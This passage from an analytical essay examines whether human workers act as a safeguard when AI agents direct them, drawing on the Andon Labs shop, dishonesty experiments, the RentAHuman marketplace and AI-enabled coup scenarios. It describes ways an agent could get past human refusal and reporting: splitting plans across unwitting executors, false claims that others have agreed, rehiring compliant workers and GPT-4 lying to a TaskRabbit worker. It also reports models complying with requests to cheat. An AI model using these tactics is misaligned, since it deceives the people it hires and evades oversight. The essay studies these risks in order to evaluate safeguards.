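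Andon Labs ran into a similar problem in its vending machine project, where it used separate language models to check the agents' messages for trouble as they came in. To save money, it gave each model only a short stretch of messages, and it found that the models often could not verify whether an agent was telling the truth. The company therefore also had a reasoning model review the history afterwards in much longer portions. A barista who sees one delivery at a time has the same difficulty, and usually nobody reviews the history afterwards.

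People in that project were better at catching mistakes when they had a say before the agent acted and knew what the business did. A customer who claimed to have a million dollars asked one agent for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. A human reviewer, whose job was to approve such steps in advance, blocked it. Anyone who knew that the business sold snacks from a machine could see that the email made no sense.

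Workers can sometimes tell that a whole plan is failing, for example when the shop they work in is empty. An employee at Andon Market told Pirate Wires (2026) that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" as a supervisor, and was more troubled that it had failed to make the shop profitable than that it had fired a colleague. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated a local reporter's verdict of "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". But Luna chose the products and prices, so the employee could not correct the problem.

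### The dismissal in August

Before the colleague was dismissed, Luna had worked without its own staff handbook for much of the shop's first few months. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, says that Luna wrote the handbook six days before hiring the employee. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook, which Andon Labs says "disappeared" from its memory, and an agent can't apply a rule that isn't in the text its model works from.

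The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. According to Stan, Luna gave increasingly serious warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the contract.

The employee also ignored sound instructions from Luna. Barmann describes a snack run on the company card that Luna approved and then cancelled, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" rather than leave the shop unattended. The freedom that let the baristas reject the oven idea also let this employee disregard good instructions, so a worker's independence helps only when the worker has better judgement than the agent and wants the business to do well. An employee who is late three times out of four also has a reason not to remind the manager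 of its lateness policy.

Andon Labs eventually stepped in. The Star reports that the company asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna at first recommended a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that an Andon Labs staff member told Luna that the employee had already received warnings, and that Luna agreed to dismissal after further prompting. Luna had apparently lost track of both its rule and its own attempts to deal with the problem.

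People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires, Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human had to deliver it. Luna was quicker to recommend a replacement, a candidate who had missed the original interview and who Andon Labs thought might not be qualified.

### Who made that decision

Much of the coverage said the AI fired the worker. The headline of Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers* (2026) ends with "and Fired One". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, lists the case in its database of AI incidents. Its entry, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), also attributes the dismissal to the AI, in a summary labelled "AI generated". Barmann was more sceptical, writing that the humans behind the project seemed to have led Luna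 to its decision.

The order of events supports Barmann. Andon Labs raised the question, directed Luna to the rule, told it about the earlier warnings and kept prompting after Luna had proposed something milder. As the legal employer, the company could have dismissed the employee without Luna's agreement or kept the employee on against its advice. Luna had been forgiving the lateness for at least several weeks and would probably have continued. Andon Labs therefore made the decision, and it had also steered the advice Luna gave.

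Luna did play some part in the dismissal. It wrote the standard that the employee failed to meet, and Andon Labs says it had not been sure that current models would choose dismissal. When the company replayed the scenario with other models, it found that the most advanced would have made the same decision and that weaker ones would have hesitated more. But a replay that includes the same prompt tests only what a model recommends after someone has raised the question, and Luna had failed to raise it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier.

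The deployer's staff, not the executors, caught Luna's lapse. The staff could read Luna's records, knew that it had written a handbook and had the authority to intervene. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires also considered the colleague unreliable, but had no way to act on that knowledge.

### Staff with little to lose

Andon Labs employs everyone who works at the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. According to Fortune, the company said "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but qualified this with "For now".

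These protections probably make staff more willing to speak up in some ways and less in others. Baristas who can't lose their wages over a joke can put the manager's mistakes on a shelf for customers to laugh at. But they also lose nothing if the agent wastes its budget, so they have less reason to prevent it. The employee who called Luna a non-entity also called the work "the easiest job I've ever had". A courier who finds jobs through a marketplace may have no guaranteed wage and no one at the deployer to call, so they might question an odd instruction less often than these staff did.

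Andon Labs also has an interest in how its experiments look. In *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company describes its business as organisations that run without humans in the loop and calls the safety they provide "a mirage". Stories of staff failing to restrain an agent support that view, and stories of agents managing well help to sell the product. Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool. Reporters have visited both sites, but the details of the dismissal and of Mona's orders come largely from the company's own posts.

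The mistakes also cost little money and were mostly harmless. Neither agent is known to have told its staff to do anything wrongful, so the staff's willingness to argue about eggs is weak evidence that they would refuse an order that could hurt someone.

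## Whether people refuse harmful instructions from an AI system

People who regard human execution as a safeguard argue that a harmful plan usually needs many people to carry it out, that some of them will refuse, and that a refusal will either stop the plan or alert someone who can. If they are right, an agent that has to work through people is safer than one that acts through software.

The more of a plan software can do, the fewer people it needs. A plan with 1,000 steps might need only three: one to open a bank account, one to collect a package and one to leave it at an address. Human refusal is therefore the strongest safeguard when a plan consists mostly of physical work, and a weak one when it is mostly digital.

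Researchers have run several experiments on whether people refuse harmful instructions from an AI system, but they have hardly studied what happens when someone refuses.

### How often people carry out dishonest instructions

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models responded to the same written instructions. Participants called principals wrote instructions for someone else to report ten die rolls on their behalf. A principal earned one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two and so on, so the most profitable instruction was to report a six every time. Another 975 people acted as the principals' agents. Each agent received four sets of instructions and could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted on one set, chosen at random.

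When told to cheat fully, with instructions such as "please cheat for the maximum", these people complied 42 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which cheating had a victim. Principals earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and had to declare it and pay a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. A new group of 869 people declared the income for them. When a principal wanted to hide all their income, people complied 26 per cent of the time and language models did so 61 per cent of the time.

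In the tax game, people and models were equally likely to reject the request outright, despite the large gap in honesty above. Both declared the full income 35 per cent of the time, but 39 per cent of people, and only 4 per cent of models, declared some of the income and hid the rest. Some of those people may have made mistakes, since about 10 per cent also under-declared when the principal had asked for honesty. Still, people in this game reduced the cheating more often than they prevented it. Reducing it helps when the harm can be larger or smaller, as with unpaid tax, but much less when a step is all or nothing, such as handing over a key.

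The gap between people and models may also have narrowed since Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which developers have replaced with several newer generations. Even these older models cheated less when the researchers added a sentence forbidding it, especially when the sentence named the exact task and came at the end of the principal's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had less effect. If developers train models that refuse wrongful steps as reliably as people do, people will no longer have this advantage over software.

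### The deployer's conscience

The deployer, as well as the executor, could refuse to go along with a harmful plan, by not starting it. Other experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to refuse in this way when they hand the work to a machine.

The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. People in one group reported their own die rolls, and about 95 per cent were honest. The other three groups delegated the reporting to a simple program. Among those who had to write an explicit rule for each number, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. Among those who chose example data to train the program, about half asked for honest reports. Among those who only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar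 results.

Setting the dial resembles how many deployers use agents. Andon Labs told Luna to open a store and make a profit, and let the agent decide how. A deployer who gives a goal like that never has to write down a dishonest step, and so may never have to decide whether to take one. In a human-executed loop, an executor can face that decision later, when reading an instruction that the deployer has never seen.

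Deployers who write out what they want are more restrained. About a quarter of principals who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They asked people and models to cheat about equally often in the die-roll game, but in the tax game they wanted models to declare slightly less of the income, an average of 83 per cent compared with 85 per cent for human agents.

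### Whether it matters that the boss is an AI

The people in these experiments followed instructions from other people. In a human-executed loop the instructions come from software, and people may not respond to them in the same way. Earp and colleagues point out that the right to give orders belongs to particular roles, so a boss may direct an employee but not the reverse. They ask whether such norms still apply when an AI system takes one of the roles.

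There is evidence that obedience to wrongful orders carries over only partly from human supervisors to AI ones. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. People consistently followed unethical instructions less when the supervisor was an AI, including in the fourth experiment, which used real incentives. The first experiment suggested a reason, since the result depended on how far people perceived the supervisor as having a mind. Age and a general tendency to comply without dissent also made a difference.

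People also seem to discount an AI supervisor's good advice, so this result is less encouraging for the safeguard than it looks. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* that people were less willing to behave morally when an AI supervisor recommended it than when a human did. They attributed this to lower "evaluation apprehension", meaning that people worried less about what an AI would think of them. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that people give an AI less moral authority in general, rather than watching it more closely for wrongdoing.

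People also followed the AI's advice more when Xu and colleagues made the AI seem more human. An agent with a human name, a warm manner and a plausible life story might therefore face little of the resistance that Lanz and colleagues measured, and an agent that hides that it is an AI, as Luna did with job applicants, might face none of it.

A more recent experiment found no resistance to begin with. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins, each worth ten cents. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button. A rule told participants to wait until a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds. Obeying cost them 12 coins, or $1.20, if the researchers picked this task for payment. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and harmed nobody.

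Half the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half learned that another participant from the same recruitment site had chosen it. The rule was equally pointless in both cases. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3 per cent obeyed it, compared with 63.9 per cent in the other group. The sample was large enough for the researchers to conclude that any real difference was too small to matter in practice.

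The two results may be compatible, because Lanz and colleagues tested unethical instructions, whereas the coin rule cost only the person who followed it. People may do pointless things for an AI as readily as for a person and still be less willing to do wrong for it. The experiments are harder to reconcile on why people obey. Participants in the coin task felt much less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow participant (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale), yet they obeyed it just as often. Timing could also explain part of the difference, since Lanz and colleagues published their results a few months after ChatGPT came out, while Suri and colleagues ran their experiment in December 2025, when taking directions from a chatbot had become ordinary. Finding out whether the resistance has faded would require repeating the earlier experiments.

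The coin result is probably the more useful of the two for an agent with a harmful plan, because most steps in such a plan look harmless to the person performing them.

People also differ in how readily they obey an AI, which averages don't show. *When Humans Obey AI* reports six studies with 972 participants and introduces a ten-item questionnaire that measures how far someone sees AI systems as legitimate authorities and defers to them. In the last study, a chatbot running on GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a die-roll task. Participants with higher scores cheated more. High scorers also tended to be less agreeable, to think less critically when using AI, and to have more of the traits that psychologists call the Dark Triad (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness). The researchers propose that some people obey an AI out of submission and others because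 it suits their own ends. These correlations help predict who will obey, but they can't be used to estimate how many people will.

### From a few cents to serious harm

All of these experiments involved trivial sums. In the die-roll game, an agent who refused to cheat gave up at most 50 cents, and there was only a one in four chance that the instruction counted, so the expected loss was at most 12.5 cents. A courier who turns down a $60 job gives up far more and may need the money, which is a reason to expect people to refuse less often outside the laboratory.

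The harm in the die-roll task was also trivial, which is a reason to expect more refusals when the harm is serious. Someone who will misreport a die roll for a stranger may well refuse to follow a woman home and report her address. Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in the task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling, so their results probably generalise to petty dishonesty at work, but nobody has shown that they generalise to violence.

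In an experiment Stanley Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants obeyed a researcher's orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest setting. When Milgram later had the researcher give the orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed to the end, and some participants gave weaker shocks than they claimed. The telephone version is the closer comparison, because an AI agent usually gives its orders by message. But Milgram's participants could hear the person they thought they were hurting, while someone hired by an AI agent often has no contact with the victim.

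Probably, a substantial share of people would refuse a plainly wrongful instruction from an AI and another substantial share would not. The exact figure is of limited importance because the effect of a refusal depends heavily on what happens next.

### Silent refusals and replacements

Suppose a plan has 20 steps that need a person, and 60 per cent of the people the agent asks refuse. That is close to the 58 per cent of cases in the die-roll game in which people did not cheat fully as instructed. Suppose also that those who refuse tell nobody, and that the agent simply asks someone else. If people decide independently, the average number it has to ask for each step is

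1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

The agent asks about 50 people instead of 20, and the plan goes ahead. If each refusal delays the plan by an hour and the steps must be done in order, the 30 refusals add 30 hours. The agent can avoid most of that delay by asking several people at once, since the chance that at least one of five will agree is about 92 per cent. If 90 per cent of people refused, the agent would still need to ask only ten people per step on average.

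An AI agent could also choose whom to ask. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, principals could pick an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls, and they preferred dishonest ones. An AI agent could similarly rehire whoever accepted its last questionable job, and the refusal rate would then fall as the plan went on.

Refusal is much more effective when the agent can't replace the person. If only one pharmacist in town can supply a drug, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the pharmacist refuses, the plan has a 60 per cent chance of stopping there. If the plan needs three such people, and each decides independently, all three agree only about 6 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Refusal is therefore more effective when a task requires a licence, security clearance or rare skill, as long as the people who have these understand what they are agreeing to.

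Quiet disobedience can work better than open refusal, because an agent that is told "no" can hire someone else, while one that receives a false report of success may base its next steps on it. The honest participants in the die-roll game disobeyed quietly, entering the true numbers without announcing that they would not cheat. How well this works depends on how carefully the agent checks. Asking for a photograph of the result would expose some saboteurs, and sending a second executor to inspect the work would expose more.

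### The chance that someone reports the plan

None of these experiments gave participants anyone to report to, so they provide no estimate of how often executors would report what an agent asked them to do. If n executors each have an independent chance r of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| People who see a request | Each reports with probability 1% | Each reports with probability 5% |
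|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

If 20 people carry out a plan and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the plan is more likely than not to be exposed. If each has a 1 per cent chance, the plan has a more than 80 per cent chance of staying secret. A plan that needs only three people will probably stay secret at either rate.

The bottom row also applies when 60 per cent of people refuse, because the agent then has to approach 50 people to fill 20 jobs. Refusals only delay the plan if everyone keeps quiet, but they also create 30 extra witnesses who might report it. If each person approached has a 5 per cent chance of reporting, the extra witnesses raise the chance of exposure from 64 to 92 per cent. People who refuse may well be more likely to report than others, since they have already decided that something was wrong. A very high refusal rate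 would matter mainly because it creates more witnesses. If 99 per cent of people refused, the agent would need to approach about 2,000 to fill 20 jobs, and even if each had only a one in a thousand chance of reporting, the chance of exposure would be about 86 per cent.

A report helps only if it arrives in time and reaches someone who acts on it. If each of twenty executors has a 5 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of the first ten reports is only 40 per cent, so a plan whose dangerous step comes halfway through will more often than not get past that step before anyone reports it. If whoever receives the reports takes only one in five seriously, each executor's effective chance of reporting drops to 1 per cent, and the chance that the plan is exposed at all falls to 18 per cent. This can easily happen, as it did in June when OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the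 warning and let the test continue.

### When people behave alike

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that each person decides independently. Real executors are likely to resemble one another, since an agent may recruit them all from the same marketplace. It may also send them all the same reassuring explanation, and if that satisfies one of them, it will probably satisfy most of the others.

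Such correlation makes exposure less likely even if the average person is just as willing to report. For example, half of all groups of executors might be trusting, so that nobody in them ever reports, and half suspicious, with a 10 per cent chance of reporting per person. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 20 people reports falls from 64 to 44 per cent, because the suspicious groups often produce two or three reports when one is enough, and the trusting groups produce none. If either everyone in a group reports or nobody does, the chance falls to 5 per cent, the same as for one person.

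Correlation between people's refusals, however, makes it harder for an agent to replace those who refuse. An average refusal rate of 60 per cent could mean that people differ in which tasks they refuse, and that the agent can find someone to do any task after two or three attempts. It could also mean that everyone refuses the same six tasks in ten because those tasks are obviously wrong. Asking more people would then not help, and the plan would stop at the first such task unless the agent could disguise it or do it some other way.

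People also respond directly to what they think others are doing. Suri and colleagues asked participants whether they would follow the coin rule if various shares of other people did. When ChatGPT had set the rule, 44 per cent said they would follow it if at most a fifth of the others did, and 66 per cent if more than four-fifths did. Others' opinions had a larger effect, with compliance rising from 44 to 74 per cent as the share who disapproved of breaking the rule went from the lowest fifth to the highest.

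An agent could exploit this by telling each recruit that everyone else has agreed, whether or not that is true. This would be harder with the baristas in Stockholm, who worked side by side and laughed together at the AI's orders. One open refusal in a workplace can encourage others, but when a courier turns down a job on a marketplace, the next courier usually can't see that anyone refused.

### Human cooperation as a limit on power

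The same reasoning applies to whole countries, because a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to follow orders. People have sometimes defeated coups by refusing. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp's supporters seized the government quarter in Berlin, but the putsch collapsed within days after workers went on a general strike and civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders.

Davidson and Hadshar, who forecast a stage of AI-directed human labour, worry that AI could remove this limit. *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*, which they wrote with Lukas Finnveden, argues that leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them would no longer need to win over human supporters. A plot that once required thousands of willing people might then need only a handful. Davidson discusses the paper in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom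 Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

On this argument, the danger comes mainly from autonomous systems. An AI system that can act only through people still depends on their cooperation, and so does a leader who has only such a system. This gives societies a reason to keep people in jobs such as policing and soldiering even after machines can do them, because each person can refuse an unlawful order.

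Rulers have always found ways to get people to cooperate, and AI could make some of them easier. The simplest is to pay people. If a higher fee raises the share who accept a task from 40 to 80 per cent, an agent has to ask an average of 1.25 people per step instead of 2.5, which halves the number of witnesses.

Persuasion may matter more in a coup, where people watch one another closely. Officers have good reason to resist if they expect the rest of the army to resist, and to go along if they believe the takeover has already succeeded. AI systems that can write to every officer individually could quickly spread the belief that it has succeeded. Participants in the coin experiment were also sensitive to what others do, though the stakes were far lower.

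People also obey out of habit. When ChatGPT had set the coin rule, 31 per cent of participants said they would follow it however few others did, even though it was pointless and cost them money. Much of a government's work requires only this habitual obedience. Payroll clerks and power engineers do the same job after a coup as before it, and may never receive an order that looks worth refusing.

These replies weaken the limit but do not remove it. Kapp's putsch failed because he needed a great many people at once, could not replace them, and had to give his orders openly. An agent that hires strangers for a few ordinary-looking errands has none of those problems. Unlike a civil servant ordered to arrest members of parliament, a driver hired to deliver a van may not know what they would be refusing.

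## What executors can know when a task is split among them

People can refuse a wrongful instruction only if they recognise what is wrong with it. In the die-roll experiments people read plain requests to cheat, so all of them could object. Suppose instead that only one person in ten sees that a step is wrong, and that 60 per cent of those who see it refuse. Then 6 per cent of people refuse, and an agent that needs 20 people has to ask about 21, compared with 50 if everyone saw the problem. If only people who see the problem report it, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one report from the 20 is about 10 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if everyone saw it.

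An agent can make a problem harder to recognise through task splitting, dividing a plan so that each executor sees only one part.

### A party in four errands

Suppose a family asks an agent to organise a surprise retirement party for a teacher, and the agent hires four strangers. One buys 60 paper plates. Another phones a community hall to ask when it closes on Friday. A third collects a folding table and leaves it at the hall, where a fourth blows up balloons. The person with the balloons will guess there is a party. The caller probably won't, because people ask halls about closing times for many reasons.

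Nobody has lied to the caller, and the agent may not have meant to withhold anything, since a clear instruction normally contains only the details a person needs. Executors therefore can't treat a missing explanation as a sign of wrongdoing, or they would have to turn down most harmless errands.

The caller doesn't know the purpose of the call, what the other executors are doing, or that the client is software. Each gap affects refusal differently, and the caller can learn one of these facts without learning the others.

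The most direct obstacle is that executors may not know a task's purpose, since the same phone call can help someone plan a party or a burglary. The agent could state the purpose, but the person making the call would have no easy way to check it. A false explanation may be worse than none, because it removes the reason to ask. When the TaskRabbit worker asked, GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment.

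Executors can know the purpose of a task and still miss a danger that comes from other parts of the plan. If the hall holds only 40 people, the party for 60 is unsafe. The buyer knows how many plates the agent ordered, and the caller could have asked about the hall's capacity, but neither has both numbers, even if both know about the party. The staff at Andon Market had the same problem with Luna's candle orders.

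An executor who doesn't know who or what is giving the orders has no one to check with. A caller who knew that an agent was acting for a family, for example, could ask to speak to the family. Lanz and colleagues found that people were more cautious about unethical orders when an AI gave them, but executors who don't know that an AI is giving the orders would not have this extra caution.

An agent that splits a plan into many small tasks has to recruit and brief more people, and some of them may meet at the hall and compare their tasks. But anyone who works out what is going on has little evidence of it. If they tell the police that a stranger paid them to ask about closing times, the police are unlikely to investigate.

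### What two researchers found on RentAHuman

RentAHuman is a labour marketplace built for AI agents to hire people. It opened on 1 February 2026, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). Its tasks have included checking that a shop exists, holding up a sign for a photo and watering a tree that looked dry.

On 20 February Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, two independent researchers, downloaded all 303 postings then visible through the site's public programming interface. Their paper, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, uses a prefix in each account's identifier to sort the postings by how the poster connected. People or programs using the website posted 204. Another 52 came through the programming interface and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets language models use outside tools. The two programmatic channels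 together accounted for 99 postings, or 32.7 per cent.

That figure is not a count of autonomous agents, because a person can write a script that posts tasks or approve each task that an agent drafts, and an agent that operates a browser looks like a website user. The median gap between programmatic postings was four minutes, compared with 34 minutes for postings on the website, and one account made 20 postings with a median gap of 28 seconds. These short gaps suggest automation, but a simple script with no language model could post just as fast.

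Two coders separately judged whether each posting was relevant to security, and then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse.

| Class of abuse | Postings | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for fraud | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as someone else at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Gathering or checking information | 12 | $10 |
| Faking interest on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 |
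| Abusing referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |

Most of the abusive work paid less than the $25 per worker that the researchers give as its median price. Four of the six classes, with 30 postings between them, had medians of $13 or less. According to the researchers' own breakdown, $25 is the median for all postings except two joke offers of about a million dollars.

Some of the other figures are also inconsistent. The six classes add up to 35 postings, but there may be only 33 distinct postings, because the coders put two of them in two classes each. Yet when the researchers tested a set of screening rules on the same data, they counted 51 abuse cases. They say they assigned every security-relevant posting to a class, and they don't explain the difference. Depending on which count is right, between 11 and 17 per cent of the postings were abusive.

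The paper also overstates how well the coders agreed. It reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for the first judgement and 0.81 for the classes, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But the coders disagreed about 24 postings in the first round, so kappa can't have been above about 0.84. If each coder flagged about a fifth of the postings, kappa was about 0.75. That is still good agreement, so the error doesn't undermine the findings much.

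### Wrongs that workers could see, and purposes they couldn't

In five of the six classes, the posting itself usually made the problem clear. One poster wanted someone to attend job interviews under another person's professional profile, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". Task splitting had hidden nothing there, and anyone who read the posting could have refused. Many people applied for such jobs anyway. A request for new email accounts drew 87 applications and a posting linked to the interview job drew 72, compared with a median of 29 per posting. These numbers suggest that recognising a dubious task often doesn't put people off, although applying is not the same as doing the work.

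The largest class was gathering or checking information. Seven of its 12 postings came from an automated system that asked people to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and report details such as its opening hours. The coders also marked a request to bring someone a cold soft drink at a venue in Barcelona as security-relevant. These tasks could contribute to a harmful plan, but so could almost any errand, and Mehta and Deshkumar had no evidence about what the requests were for. Even with access to all 303 postings, they knew little more about the purpose of the library calls than a worker would. The class may therefore include many harmless tasks, and the coders may have missed harmful ones among the other postings.

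Workers knew even less about who was hiring them. Each of the 303 postings had a field for the type of poster. It read "other" for two postings, "founder" for one, and "human" for the remaining 300, including all 99 from programmatic channels. The account prefix revealed the channel, but a worker could use it only by querying the programming interface and knowing what the prefix meant.

The postings were public, so a worker who wanted to see the rest of a plan could have looked for the poster's other tasks. But posters could change their display names, and the account that made 20 postings used the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". An agent could also post the other parts on a different site. Some of the abusive postings carried RentAHuman's "certified" badge, which may have reassured workers who had doubts.

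The opposite confusion also occurs, when people direct what looks like an autonomous agent. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, tried to find work on the site in February. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes an offer of $110 from an agent called Adi to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When Rogers hesitated, the agent sent ten messages in 24 hours. Futurism's *Boss Moves* reports that Rogers accepted the delivery, then dropped it after learning that it was a marketing stunt. Becher cites Rogers' complaint that human founders were micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their companies. Rogers could refuse once he understood the purpose, but he understood it only because the marketing was part of the delivery, and he would have known much less if he had been given a sealed envelope.

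### How many people actually did the work

The February study measured what posters asked for and provides much less evidence of what anyone did. It covers the public postings as they stood about three weeks after the launch, and 57 per cent of them dated from 5 to 9 February. The researchers call it a convenience sample and warn that early users may not be typical.

The 303 postings offered 12,049 places, because one posting can hire hundreds of people, but posters had filled only 295 of those places, or about 2 per cent. The paper reports that 295 of the 303 postings were at least partly filled, but that can't be right, because it also attributes 194 of the 295 to just nine postings. Of the 37 postings marked "completed", 35 had no worker recorded.

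The records may miss some completed work. One of the researchers applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid, so the job would not appear as filled even though the poster got what they wanted.

Other accounts of the platform's activity conflict. Patricia Tani, one of its founders, said by March that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), citing the German newspaper Die Zeit, reports that a researcher downloaded the platform's unprotected data and found no completed bookings on any profile, and more than 400,000 duplicates among 500,000 profiles. Die Zeit also concluded that a bot known for hiring people was probably under human control. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and tells the story partly to advertise them, so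 its summary warrants some caution. The two figures may also measure different things, because agents can book a person directly or advertise a task, and a tally of bookings might leave out advertised tasks. Either way, the platform is better evidence of what agents could ask strangers to do than of how often they have done so.

### The platform since February

RentAHuman is still running and has grown, at least by its own count. It now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, compared with about 590,000 workers in March. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists it among its companies. In Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* profile, the founder Alexander Liteplo describes the business as turning people into "API's endpoints", meaning services that software can call on.

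Some listings now label the requester as an agent or bot. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and analysed the 779 that advertised a real task. Of these, 71 RentAHuman listings named an agent or bot as the requester, and 676 listings labelled the requester as human. Some workers could therefore learn that they might be working for software. But either the user or the platform supplies the label, nobody has verified it, and it doesn't show who designed or supervised the task.

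Posters learn much more about workers than workers learn about posters. In YeckehZaare's sample, posters asked for something that identified the worker in 31 per cent of listings, asked for photographs in 37 per cent and required the worker to use a personal or other outside account in 24 per cent. On its home page, RentAHuman advises posters to check a worker's verification before choosing, but gives workers no similar advice about posters.

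Physical action was required in 75 per cent of listings with an agent or bot label, compared with 45 per cent of those with a human label. That would make sense if agents mostly hire people for what software can't do. However, the agent-labelled listings came from only 20 display names, so a few busy posters could account for the difference, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as unconfirmed.

The market also looks smaller than the number of profiles suggests. Posters had already cancelled more than half of the 779 listings. RentAHuman's rivals were nearly empty. In August, for example, GoHireHumans had four postings and Human Pages had none open.

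No injury, prosecution or identified victim appears to have been publicly linked to a RentAHuman task. With so few confirmed jobs, that is weak evidence that the arrangement is safe. Harm from a split task would also be hard to trace, because victims might meet one executor or none, and would have no reason to connect an executor they met with a posting.

### What ordinary gig work already hides

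Couriers rarely know what is in a parcel, and people who label images online often don't learn what the labels are for. Disreputable jobs are not new either. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance marketplace, involved abuse such as creating accounts or solving CAPTCHAs. The figure for RentAHuman is much lower, at 11 to 17 per cent, although the studies may have defined abuse differently.

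Older marketplaces give workers some ways to respond. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lists prohibited uses and directs users to a "Report this HIT" link (a HIT is a single task). The link helps workers who spot a bad task, but not those whose own part looks harmless.

Agents make it easier for a client to split a plan. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by a lawyer who signed up as a worker, argues that an agent can spread hundreds of small tasks across anonymous workers in the time a person takes to write one email. A human organiser would need to write each task, answer questions and put the results together. An agent can do all of this with little effort from the client, and can change later tasks based on earlier answers.

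An agent that splits a task can also leave the client as ignorant of the plan as the workers are. A person who divides a job among couriers knows the plan, but a deployer who gives an agent a broad goal may never see the tasks it posts. The teacher's family might know only that there will be a party on Friday, while the four executors know only their errands. The whole plan might be found only in the agent's records.

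## Moral responsibility: no one to blame, or the wrong person

If neither the workers nor the client knew the plan, it is hard to say who deserves blame when someone gets hurt. People may conclude that nobody does, because software made the decision. Or they may blame the executor, who is often the only person the victim saw.

Suppose a letting company asks an AI agent to get an empty flat ready for new tenants by Friday. An electrician needs the power off, so the agent pays a stranger $40 through a labour marketplace to turn off switch 4 in the basement. The switch also cuts power to the flat next door, where a man relies on an oxygen machine, and he ends up in hospital. The agent had access to the company's email account, but never opened an old email there that mentions the shared circuit.

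### Control and knowledge

Being responsible for a harm can mean having caused it, having had the job of preventing it, owing compensation for it, or deserving blame for it. The stranger caused the man's injury but may not deserve blame for it. Philosophers usually require both control and knowledge for blame. The person must have been free to act differently, and must have known what they were doing and what could come of it, or have been at fault for not knowing. For example, a surgeon who operates on the wrong knee is at fault for not knowing which knee was correct if the chart was at the end of the bed.

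The executor had full control over the switch and could have turned down the job. People are responsible for what they do even when others would have done the same, so it is no excuse that the agent might have hired someone else. But the executor didn't know about the neighbour. Nothing in the request hinted at one, and people turn off power for electricians every day, so the executor doesn't deserve blame.

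The letting company didn't know about the instruction either. But it chose the goal, gave the agent money and could have required it to check with staff before cutting off anyone's power. It also had the email. A company that lets software arrange physical work in an occupied building has good reason to find out what could go wrong, so it probably deserves some blame for carelessness.

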